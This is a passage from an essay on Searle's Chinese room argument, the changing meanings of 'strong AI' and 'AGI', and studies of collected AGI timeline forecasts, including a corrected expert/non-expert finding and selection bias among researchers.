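In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader would infer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank wrote in 1978 that the program "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge".

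Searle took the more general claim from Newell and Simon, who by his account had written in 1963 that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people. He liked how straightforward this was. People say that an automatic door "understands" instructions from its photoelectric cell, and Searle thought the issue would not be worth discussing if Schank's program understood stories only in that sense.

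While weak AI in Searle's sense treats the computer mainly as "a very powerful tool" for studying the mind, strong AI makes two bolder claims:

- Computers with the right programs "can be literally said to understand and have other cognitive states".
- Those programs also explain human thought, so that "the programs are themselves the explanations".

Searle thought Schank's work supported neither claim. He added in a note that he was not saying Schank himself held them, though what Schank wrote in 1978 suggests that he did.

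### The room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch and then a third, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program and the symbols he hands back the answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.

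He also answers questions about stories in English, and from the outside his answers in the two languages look equally good. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, while in Chinese he knows only which symbols go with which.

Searle didn't number his steps in 1980, but the argument amounts to this:

1. A man who knows no Chinese could follow by hand a program whose answers match a native speaker's.
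2. He would still understand no Chinese.
3. If he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does.
4. It makes no difference which program he follows.
5. It makes no difference if the symbols come from cameras and control a robot's limbs.
6. Therefore running a program is never enough for understanding, and strong AI in Searle's sense is false.

Searle needs premise 5 only against people who think a program plus a body would be enough for a mind. Strong AI in his sense is the claim that the right program is enough by itself, so premises 1 to 4 would refute it.

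*Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (Searle, 1990) gives a shorter version of the argument, based on three axioms. The first is that programs are purely formal, meaning that they deal with the shapes of symbols, or syntax. The second is that minds have contents, or semantics, as when a thought about an election is about that election. The third is that syntax is not enough for semantics. Searle concluded that programs are not enough for minds, and called this a "simple and decisive refutation".

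Russell and Norvig disagree in *Philosophical Foundations*. They point out that the third axiom denies functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. Anyone who accepts functionalism will reject the axiom, so the argument depends on whether people find the Chinese room a convincing reason to accept it. Russell and Norvig think the room is convincing only to those who were already inclined to believe the axiom.

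### The systems reply

Critics at Berkeley, Searle's university, attacked premise 3. They held that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. The man is like a computer's central processor, which nobody expects to understand anything by itself.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word meant "hamburger". Searle concluded that the system couldn't understand Chinese either, because it would be only a part of the man.

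That last step is weak. In a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland notes that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve one on paper. David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao. The answers would express memories and opinions that are not Searle's. If running the program creates any understanding, it seems to belong to someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that nobody understands.

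Searle also found it implausible that the man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese when the man alone doesn't. But the system would need an enormous amount of paper. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which would fill about 70,000 volumes of 500 pages at 5,000 numbers a page. Producing one word, or part of a word, takes roughly two arithmetical operations per weight, so a man doing one operation a second would need about 11,000 years. These figures are a reason to distrust an intuition formed by picturing a man with a ledger, though they don't affect the logic of Searle's argument.

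The systems reply doesn't show that the room understands Chinese. Searle complained that its supporters merely insisted that the room must understand, and he was right that good answers alone don't prove that it does. But Searle claimed to refute strong AI, and he did not establish premise 3, which he needed for the refutation.

### The brain-simulator reply

Another group of critics, at Berkeley and MIT, attacked premise 4. They imagined a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads the story and answers questions about it, instead of using restaurant scripts. They argued that if this program doesn't understand the story, then neither does she.

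Searle thought this an odd reply for believers in strong AI, who had wanted to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then changed the example so that the man operates a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The rules specify which valves to open, and Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. According to Searle, the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firings but not their causal power to produce understanding, just as a simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

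Russell and Norvig reply that a simulation of addition is addition, and that a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like addition or more like rain, which a simulation does not produce.

They also describe a thought experiment that they associate mainly with Moravec. Surgeons replace a patient's neurons, one at a time, with electronic devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the patient's behaviour stays the same. Moravec is convinced that the patient would remain conscious. Searle thinks the patient's consciousness would gradually disappear, and that as it faded, they would hear their own voice report seeing a red object that they could no longer see.

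Russell and Norvig consider two explanations for the reports. One is that whatever makes an ordinary person say "ouch" is still operating, in which case the electronic brain is conscious. The other is that consciousness has no effect on what people say, even in ordinary brains. They can't rule out the second, but most people would find it hard to believe. The experiment doesn't quite defend strong AI in Searle's sense, because the devices are physical parts wired into a head. Searle accepts that materials other than neurons might have the right causal powers, but he denies that a program could supply them regardless of what it runs on.

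The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected in 1990 that a man working alone is nothing like a brain, in which vast numbers of cells work at once. Searle replied with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English, each doing the job of a few nodes in a neural network. None of them understands Chinese, and he thought it just as clear that the hall as a whole doesn't either. One man could also do all their work in sequence, since any parallel computation can run one step at a time. If Searle's argument works, it therefore applies to today's language models as much as to Schank's scripts.

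### The robot reply

Critics at Yale thought the room lacked understanding because it had no contact with the world. People learn what hamburgers are by seeing, cooking and eating them. If the computer were put in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, the critics argued, its symbols could come to stand for things. This reply denies premise 5.

Searle answered the robot reply by imagining his room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and just matches shapes as before. He also pointed out that the reply "tacitly concedes" that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols, because it adds causal connections with the world.

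Someone who relies on the robot reply does give up strong AI as Searle defined it. His other answer is less convincing because it again assumes that the whole machine can't understand anything the man inside doesn't. Anyone who rejected premise 3 will reject this assumption too.

### Perfect answers and no dates

Searle's argument sets no limit on what a machine can do. In premise 1, he grants that the machine's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he says that a system can have human abilities in some area without understanding. In 1990 he denied having tried to prove that computers can't think, or that only biological systems can. He regarded the issue as "up for grabs" and wrote that we might one day create artificial systems that think.

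A forecaster who expects machines to do every office job by 2030 can therefore accept Searle's whole argument without changing the forecast, and so can one who expects it in 2300. The argument would support long timelines only if some jobs were impossible without real understanding. Searle doesn't argue for that, and his Chinese room thought experiment suggests the opposite, at least for conversation.

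Success at these jobs doesn't refute Searle either, because his thought experiment already assumes perfect answers. *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, an article in the Nonzero newsletter, credits ChatGPT and other language models with finally completing the refutation of Searle, but what goes on inside the models is more relevant to that than the quality of their answers. If they turn out to represent hamburgers in much the way that people do, a functionalist would count that as evidence of understanding, though Searle, who died in 2025, would presumably have considered it more syntax.

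### From a thesis to a kind of machine

The meaning of "strong AI" began to shift while people still used the term for a claim about minds. In the 2003 edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig kept strong AI close to Searle's meaning, but they defined weak AI as the claim that machines could "act as if they were intelligent". Searle's weak AI is about computers as research tools and includes no prediction about how well machines will perform. Someone could accept that computer models help psychologists and still doubt that any machine will ever act intelligently in all areas.

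In August 2005 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean a level of ability. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), taken from his Forbes article, describes it as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". He estimated that matching all the regions of the brain would take 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by around 2020.

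In *Against Strong AI*, Tyler explains the change this way: people overheard experts discussing the strong and weak hypotheses, didn't understand much of the philosophy, and assumed that the adjectives described the machines. This is a plausible guess. Tyler also attributes Russell and Norvig's version of weak AI to Searle, so even someone writing about the term's history had lost track of its original meaning. Tyler advises avoiding the term altogether.

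By 2019, lecture notes at Simon Fraser University defined strong AI as a system that can do everything a human can do, and weak AI as one that can do something as well as a human or better. A pocket calculator is weak AI by that definition. Other teachers separate the question of ability from the philosophical one. Students of Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, for example, are expected to explain how the distinction between narrow and general AI differs from the philosophical debate about weak and strong AI.

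The same machine can now get opposite labels, depending on whose definitions are used. Searle would say that a machine that did all office work superbly but understood none of it would lend no support to strong AI. For Russell and Norvig, it would prove the weak AI hypothesis. Kurzweil, in his 2005 terms, would call it strong AI.

### "Artificial general intelligence" and its opposite

The term "artificial general intelligence," which has largely replaced "strong AI" in forecasts, is older than Kurzweil's article. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in 1997 in work on future weapons that he presented at a nanotechnology conference. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he warned that nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence had implications far beyond the Pentagon's plans. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason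 with general knowledge, and can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His definition concerns what machines can do, so a machine could meet it without being conscious.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a collection of essays on machines with broad abilities. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence", apparently without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book came out under that title in 2007, and an annual conference on AGI began the next year. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, which helped make a fringe term respectable.

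In 2005, Kurzweil defined "narrow" AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks", in a passage quoted by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. His examples include programs that route emails, diagnose heart disease and land aeroplanes. At the time, he used "strong" as the opposite of "narrow".

The vocabularies of strong AI and AGI later merged. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) uses "strong AI" in its title but contrasts narrow AI with AGI in its text. Kurzweil changed his wording too. In remarks on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls predicting in 1999 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He says that about 80% of the experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 agreed that "we would reach AGI" but thought it would take a hundred years. Those experts are unlikely to have used that term in 2000, before Goertzel's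 book had made it familiar.

### Grades, scores and objections

Since 2023 most serious attempts to define AGI have replaced the yes-or-no question with some kind of measurement. The *Levels of AGI* paper by Morris and colleagues sorts general systems by how well they perform across a wide range of non-physical tasks:

| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
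| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" and listed no system at the higher levels of general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues instead give each system a percentage score based on ten equally weighted abilities, and call it AGI only if it scores 100%. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, scored 27%.

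The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the search for a threshold is a mistake, and titled a 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the view behind their reasoning, that a "long causal chain" separates a gain in ability from its effects on society, and that the benefits and risks come when people deploy a system, not when someone develops it. On this view, businesses and governments would learn very little about what to do next from a company's announcement that it has built AGI.

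This is good advice for anyone waiting for a single day when everything changes. It is a weaker objection to forecasting, since a forecaster can pick a test and predict when a machine will pass it, even if nothing dramatic follows. Bess also expects gradual improvements to blur the line between narrow AI and AGI, but reports that many experts believe machines past the threshold could start to improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by redesigning itself. A definition of AGI won't settle their disagreement with these experts, which is about what highly capable machines could do before anyone else adopts them.

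Yann LeCun objects to the word "general". In December 2025 he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general because people can't conceive of most of the problems they can't solve. He supported this with a calculation about sight, starting from the optic nerve's roughly one million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and a visual task amounts to answering yes or no to each. The number of possible tasks is therefore 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000, an exponent with more than 300,000 digits. A brain with 100 trillion synapses, at 32 bits each, could have 2 raised to the power 3.2 quadrillion different wirings, an exponent with only 16 digits. Even if every wiring performed a different task, brains could perform only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks.

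Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, which seems right. Almost all the tasks in his calculation are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would want from a machine, and the usual definitions of AGI measure machines against human abilities, not against every conceivable task. He is right that "general" implies more than these definitions require. He prefers the name "advanced machine intelligence", which he also uses for his current research programme.

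Others think general machine intelligence already exists. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and Peter Norvig, the co-author of the textbook, published "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They compared the language models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as an early general-purpose computer despite its many faults. In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current models already have human-level intelligence. They pointed out that people don't expect any one human to be good at everything.

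Money sometimes depends on how AGI is defined. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profit. This definition may suit a contract, but a system's profits depend on its price and competitors as well as its abilities.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose that in 2020 someone predicted AGI by the end of 2025, and consider GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

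The prediction came true by the *Levels of AGI* standard if "AGI" includes the emerging level. GPT-5 could write, program, translate, solve mathematical problems and discuss almost any subject, and it was much more capable than the 2023 models that Morris and colleagues had already placed at that level.

The prediction failed by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 and gave it a score of 57%. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories, so even full marks on everything else would have left it at 90%.

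The forecaster, the date and the model are the same in both cases. If the forecaster never said which standard they meant, nobody can fairly judge the prediction right or wrong.

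## What collections of past forecasts show

Simon's and Minsky's forecasts are famous largely because they were so wrong, which makes them a poor guide to how AI forecasters have done overall. Between 2012 and 2016, a few researchers tried to get a fairer picture by collecting as many forecasts that gave a date for general AI as they could find and looking for patterns. Their most widely quoted result, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, came from misreading a spreadsheet.

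### Ninety-five dates

The Singularity Institute, which worried about dangerous AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, to collect predictions about AI from the literature. They found 257, going back to 1950. Most gave no date, and some were arguments that AI is impossible, for instance because computers have no bodies. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

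Very few of the 95 forecasters had written anything as convenient as "a 50% chance by 2040". Armstrong therefore reduced each prediction to a single "median" date, using these rules:

- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the middle of it.
- If the prediction summarised a survey, he took the median expert's answer and counted the whole survey as one prediction.
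- If the prediction was about a machine somewhat below or above human level, he used its date unchanged, because the collection had about as many of one kind as of the other.

These rules can shift a date by decades. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives an example in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" probably means much the same thing as someone who expects it "within about 100 years", but if "within" counts as a range, the second person's date comes out 50 years earlier. Armstrong decided such cases one at a time, after reading extracts from the originals. When he released the spreadsheet, in *AI timeline prediction data*, he included a version without his dates and encouraged others to work out their own.

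The experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Seven of the 95 predictions fell after 2100, including Armstrong's own guess, made in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. He no longer stood by it. Whenever general AI comes, many of these predictions will have been wrong by decades, though their median could still be about right.

### Always twenty years away

According to a common stereotype, forecasters always predict that AI is twenty or thirty years off. A forecaster who picks such a date gets credit for working on something important and will probably have retired before anyone can check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for a slightly shorter range, with 34 of the 95 predictions putting AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. In an earlier blog post on the same data, *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, Armstrong reported that half of the predictions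 fell between 15 and 30 years ahead, once those more than 75 years ahead were excluded.

Armstrong and Sotala also looked separately at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. These had much the same spread as the others, and they thought it likely that recent forecasters were repeating their predecessors' errors. They may be right, but 15 predictions are too few to say much about the shape of a spread. General machine intelligence also did not exist in 2012, so anyone scoring the forecasts then could identify those that were too early but not those that were too late, even by decades.

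A forecast can also stay the same distance ahead without being biased. Suppose a forecaster thinks that general AI, if it hasn't already arrived, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of going twenty years without it is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the forecaster's median is twenty years ahead. If ten years pass and the forecaster learns nothing about how close the field is, the median will still be twenty years ahead. These forecasts are consistent, though it may be hard to follow AI for ten years and learn nothing about how close it is.

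The collection is little help in finding out whether real forecasters behaved this way, because few of its predictions are old. AI Impacts compared predictions made before 2000 with later ones and found that the predicted dates were about equally far ahead in both groups. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so a large difference would be surprising.

The exception is a group of six predictions from before 1980. All six expected AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. The founders' generation therefore seems to have been more optimistic than later forecasters, which is evidence against the idea that forecasters always expect AI to be the same number of years away.

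Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still describe the 15-to-25-year pattern as a known bias in expert forecasts. They add that the pattern comes from a limited dataset, a caveat that usually gets too little weight.

### Just in time to live forever

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her male colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She gathered public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the year each forecaster would turn seventy. According to the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, the two years matched for every forecaster.

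Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly combined her observation with a similar one by the journalist Joel Garreau to form the "Maes-Garreau law", which he set out in *The Maes-Garreau Point* on his blog, The Technium. The law says that forecasters usually date favourable predictions about future technology within their own lifetimes. Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI is supposed to transform everything, and found that even if all the forecasters lived to 100, only about half would be alive on the dates they predicted for it.

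The law fits the larger collection poorly. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Kelly's looser version fits no better. In a comment below Armstrong's blog post, Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and counted 31 predictions of AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 of AI after it. Counting only each person's earliest prediction, he got 19 and 27.

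AI Impacts also tested the law by measuring the correlation between forecasters' ages and the number of years they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI in the year they turned 80, a thirty-year-old would say 50 years, a sixty-year-old would say 20, and the correlation would be −1. In the data it was −0.017, which is practically zero.

Maes may still have been right about her colleagues. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that copying your mind into a computer might save you from death, while a machine that can do office work would not. The desire to live forever could therefore bias forecasts of mind copying without much affecting forecasts of such machines.

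### The wrong column

Armstrong and Sotala reported that 62 of the 95 predictions came from experts and 33 from non-experts, and that the two groups' predictions looked nearly identical. For example, 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones placed general machine intelligence 16 to 25 years ahead. They found no evidence in the data that experts predicted any better than journalists or amateurs.

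Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who had used the spreadsheet for several other analyses, noticed that it had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traces the mistake to an apparent misunderstanding between the two authors. Sotala had used eight columns to record how each forecaster arrived at a date, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority", and this last label was taken to mean that the forecaster was an expert.

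As far as Grace could tell, the label actually meant that the date rested on an expert's unexplained opinion, whether the forecaster's own or somebody else's. The comparison was therefore between these two mixtures:

| Counted as experts (62) | Counted as non-experts (33) |
|---|---|
| Experts who gave a date without reasons | Experts who gave a model or an argument |
| Non-experts who relied on experts | Non-experts who relied on something else |
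| | Restatements and unclear cases |

This explanation fits the numbers exactly, since 62 predictions have the "expert authority" label and 33 don't. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good, appear in both groups, so the study partly compared them with themselves. It also counted Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, as an expert, and Ben Goertzel, who edited the first book on artificial general intelligence, as a non-expert.

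Grace thought too many of the labels were doubtful for the result to reveal much about experts, though she did not think they were random. She saw only about ten that were obviously dubious as a guide to expertise, but another thirty or so were doubtful for other reasons. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction, blamed a "communication error", and noted that Grace could catch the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

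Armstrong supplied new figures for Grace's post, grouping forecasters by occupation. Of the predictions by general AI researchers, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. He still saw a preference for that period in every group except the last, but called the data "incredibly sparse", and the 54% is probably seven people out of thirteen.

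The corrected data no longer show that experts and non-experts give the same dates. They also don't show that experts are more accurate, because the two groups could give different dates and both be wrong. Even if the dates had matched, that would have been weak evidence against expertise, because non-experts may get their dates from experts, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) observes.

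Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason for distrusting expert timelines, and the error doesn't affect it. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but someone who forecasts general AI for 2045 has never seen such a machine and may wait decades for feedback.

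The mistaken finding is still being repeated. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for making general AI safe. They cite a 2015 version of Armstrong and Sotala's study and don't mention the correction, which was nine years old by then. Their conclusion that nobody should put great weight on a single timeline doesn't depend on the finding, because experts disagree with one another by decades.

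### Eighteen years between colleagues

AI Impacts also reduced the collection from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results, statements that weren't really about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart. It added a few predictions that the original search had missed.

It also interpreted the statements differently from Armstrong, by asking when each one implied that AI was more likely than not to exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives no such date, only a year in which AI is still unlikely. These are the results for predictions made since 2000:

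| Group | People | Median year by which AI is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | about 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The median forecast for general AI was 18 years earlier among people working on it than among other AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* (2020), the two groups' forecasts differed by about five years among their most optimistic members and by sixty years or more among their least optimistic.

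The figure of 18 years is very uncertain. Even if the 13 were a random sample of everyone working on general AI, a 95% confidence interval for the median date across that field would run from the third-earliest of their dates to the third-latest. The predictions also span at least twelve years, and AI Impacts did not check whether one group had made its predictions earlier than the other. Someone who said "in 25 years" meant 2028 if they said it in 2003 and 2037 if they said it in 2012, so part of the gap could come from timing rather than optimism.

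Questionnaires avoid this problem by asking everybody at about the same time. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, which Müller and Bostrom describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, people at a conference on general AI gave a median of 2040 and a group of the most-cited AI authors gave 2050. Alexander Kruel, a blogger who interviewed researchers by email in 2011 and 2012, got medians of 2031 from those working on general AI and 2062 from other AI researchers. The general AI group gave the earlier median in both cases, by 10 years in the first and 31 in the second.

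### Where the forecasts came from

Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the original search for the Singularity Institute, later went through the 65 remaining forecasts and asked who had made them. About 70% came from three clusters:

- Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- Eighteen came from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, or who corresponded regularly with people on them.
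- Twenty-three came from Kruel's interviews, whose subjects included AI researchers but also a historian and a prize-winning mathematician.

This is roughly what you would expect from how the search was done, since the searchers collected forecasts that were easy for them to find. MIRI had created LessWrong, the forum that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been very active on one of the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser thinks that people with friends in machine learning might have found a rather different set, and in his own reading he found several forecasts that the collection had missed.

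A sample like this can refute a sweeping claim, such as the claim that forecasters always expect AI within their own lifetimes. Sotala's 34 counterexamples are enough to do that, however he collected them. But the sample can't be used to estimate what share of AI researchers expected general AI within twenty years, because most researchers never published a date and these 65 predictions are not a random sample. It is also a poor record of how opinion changed. A rise in long forecasts after 1990 might mean that the field had become more cautious, or only that different people had started discussing the subject.

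The 65 forecasts also contain less information than 65 independent ones would, because people who read the same mailing lists tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two of the eighteen futurists had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all eighteen dates would be about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

### Volunteers and respondents

Nobody has to announce a date for general AI, and those who do may be the people with something exciting to announce. A survey also reaches people who would never have written an article about it. AI Impacts therefore compared several surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people:

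| Survey | Median in the survey | Median in similar public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews, general-AI researchers | 2031 | 2033 |
| Kruel's interviews, other AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 |
| Conference on general AI, 2009 (21 people) | 2040 | 2033 |
| Bainbridge, 2005 (26 people in technology) | 2085 | 2062 |

Three more surveys had mixed groups of respondents, and their median dates fell within the range of the matching statements. Overall, AI Impacts estimated that the surveys gave dates up to two decades later than the statements did, and called the comparison "rough and non-rigorous". Armstrong and Sotala had also found that survey answers gave later dates, but they had compared only the 1972 survey with statements mostly from recent decades.

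"Rough" is a fair description of this comparison. AI Impacts counted Kruel's interviews both as a survey and as statements, so they appear in both columns. The largest difference is between Bainbridge's survey and the statements of six people classed as "others". AI Impacts gives the median for those six as 2062 here and 2101 elsewhere. With 2101, the survey's median would be 16 years earlier than theirs instead of 23 years later.

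Another problem may hide part of the difference. Surveys usually ask for the year in which the chance of AI reaches 50%, but someone who writes that AI will certainly exist by 2060 might give 2040 as a median. The collection would still record 2060, so public statements can make people seem more cautious than they are.

AI Impacts estimates that people's tendency to volunteer exciting views moves the median of public statements earlier by less than ten years. It expects a larger shift, of around two decades, because optimists are more likely to become experts. Surveying experts does not remove this second bias, and surveying them at a conference on general AI probably makes it worse.

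## Why researchers expect their own approach to succeed

People who work on general AI expect it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers do, and researchers in each camp tend to think their own method will achieve it first. The most obvious explanation is wishful thinking, but the same pattern could appear among researchers who judged everything honestly or who knew more than their colleagues.

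Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, suggested three reasons for the gap:

- Selection: people who think general AI is near are more likely to choose to work on it.
- The planning fallacy: people underestimate how long their own projects will take.
- Expertise: general AI really is near, and the people closest to the work find out first.

If specialists predict earlier dates for general machine intelligence because they know more, everyone else should move their own dates towards the specialists'. But the specialists' dates are too early if the reason is selection, meaning that optimists are more likely to enter the field, or the planning fallacy, meaning that people underestimate how long their own projects will take.

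Grace tried to tell the three explanations apart by the shape of the forecasts. The planning fallacy might shrink every waiting time by the same proportion, so that 10 years became 5 and 100 became 50. Selection would make the specialists look like the most optimistic part of the wider field. Expertise might lead specialists to give dates that nobody else gives, or a narrower range of dates. She concluded that all three would produce similar curves and roughly fit the data. For example, proportional shrinking and selection would both make the two groups' most optimistic members nearly agree and their least optimistic members differ widely, as AI Impacts found.

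### Who joins the field

Suppose general AI is 50 years away. People choosing a career guess how far away it is. Their guesses are right on average, but they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years, so about two thirds fall between 30 and 70. Only people who guess less than 40 years go into the field.

About 31% of the guesses fall below the cut-off of 40 years, and those guesses average about 27 years. The full set of guesses has a mean of 50 years and a standard deviation of 20, so the cut-off is half a standard deviation below the mean. At that point the standard bell curve has a height of 0.352, and 0.309 of its area lies to the left, which gives an average of 50 − 20 × 0.352/0.309 for the guesses below the cut-off.

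In this example, the field's average guess is 23 years too early only because of who joined it, not because anyone reasoned badly or exaggerated. The 69% who stayed out guess 60 years on average, which is 10 years too late, so the smaller group has the larger error. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that, among real researchers too, most of the bias should be in the specialists' estimates, because far more people work outside general AI than in it.

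Specialists make far more than their share of the published forecasts, so these errors don't cancel out as they would if everyone's guess counted equally. In the collection AI Impacts used, specialists made nearly a third of the statements from 2000 or later.

The example assumes that differences between guesses are pure noise and that nobody learns after joining. If those who guessed early dates knew something, less of the 23 years would be error. If experience moved each entrant's guess halfway to the truth, the average would be 39 years, still 11 too early. AI Impacts thinks the real effect is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups, and accepts that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation for those gaps.

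Selection also affects opinion among researchers who stay out of AI companies. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025) reports a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce general AI. Company leaders were then saying that it might be a year or two away. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that the difference might simply reflect how people choose careers, because people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join a company that is spending heavily on them. If he is right, neither group is a neutral sample of opinion.

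### Five equally good approaches

A similar effect can make every camp overrate its own method. Suppose there are five approaches to general AI and each would take 50 years. Each newcomer estimates the time for all five, with independent errors of standard deviation 20 years, and joins the camp whose approach looks quickest.

The best of five random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. The typical newcomer therefore expects the chosen approach to take about 27 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence) and each of the other four to take about 56. Members of all five camps believe their own approach is nearly thirty years ahead of the others, although all five are equally promising.

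Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the lot was worth. The average error grows with the number of approaches, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when one approach is clearly better than the rest, because people then choose it on its merits rather than because of a lucky error.

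One remedy is to ask everyone about every approach. In the example, the newcomers' average estimate for any one approach is the correct 50 years, because the high estimates from people who rejected it balance the low estimates from people who chose it. This works only if the errors are independent. If the same impressive demonstration misled everyone, the average would also be wrong.

When doubters leave a research camp, its members become more optimistic on average, even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Louis Castricato, for example, was in his eighth year of studying language models when he decided that the field had "passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research" (Fortune, June 2026). He quit his doctorate at Brown University and founded a company to build AI that can understand and navigate a world.

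### Late projects and early knowledge

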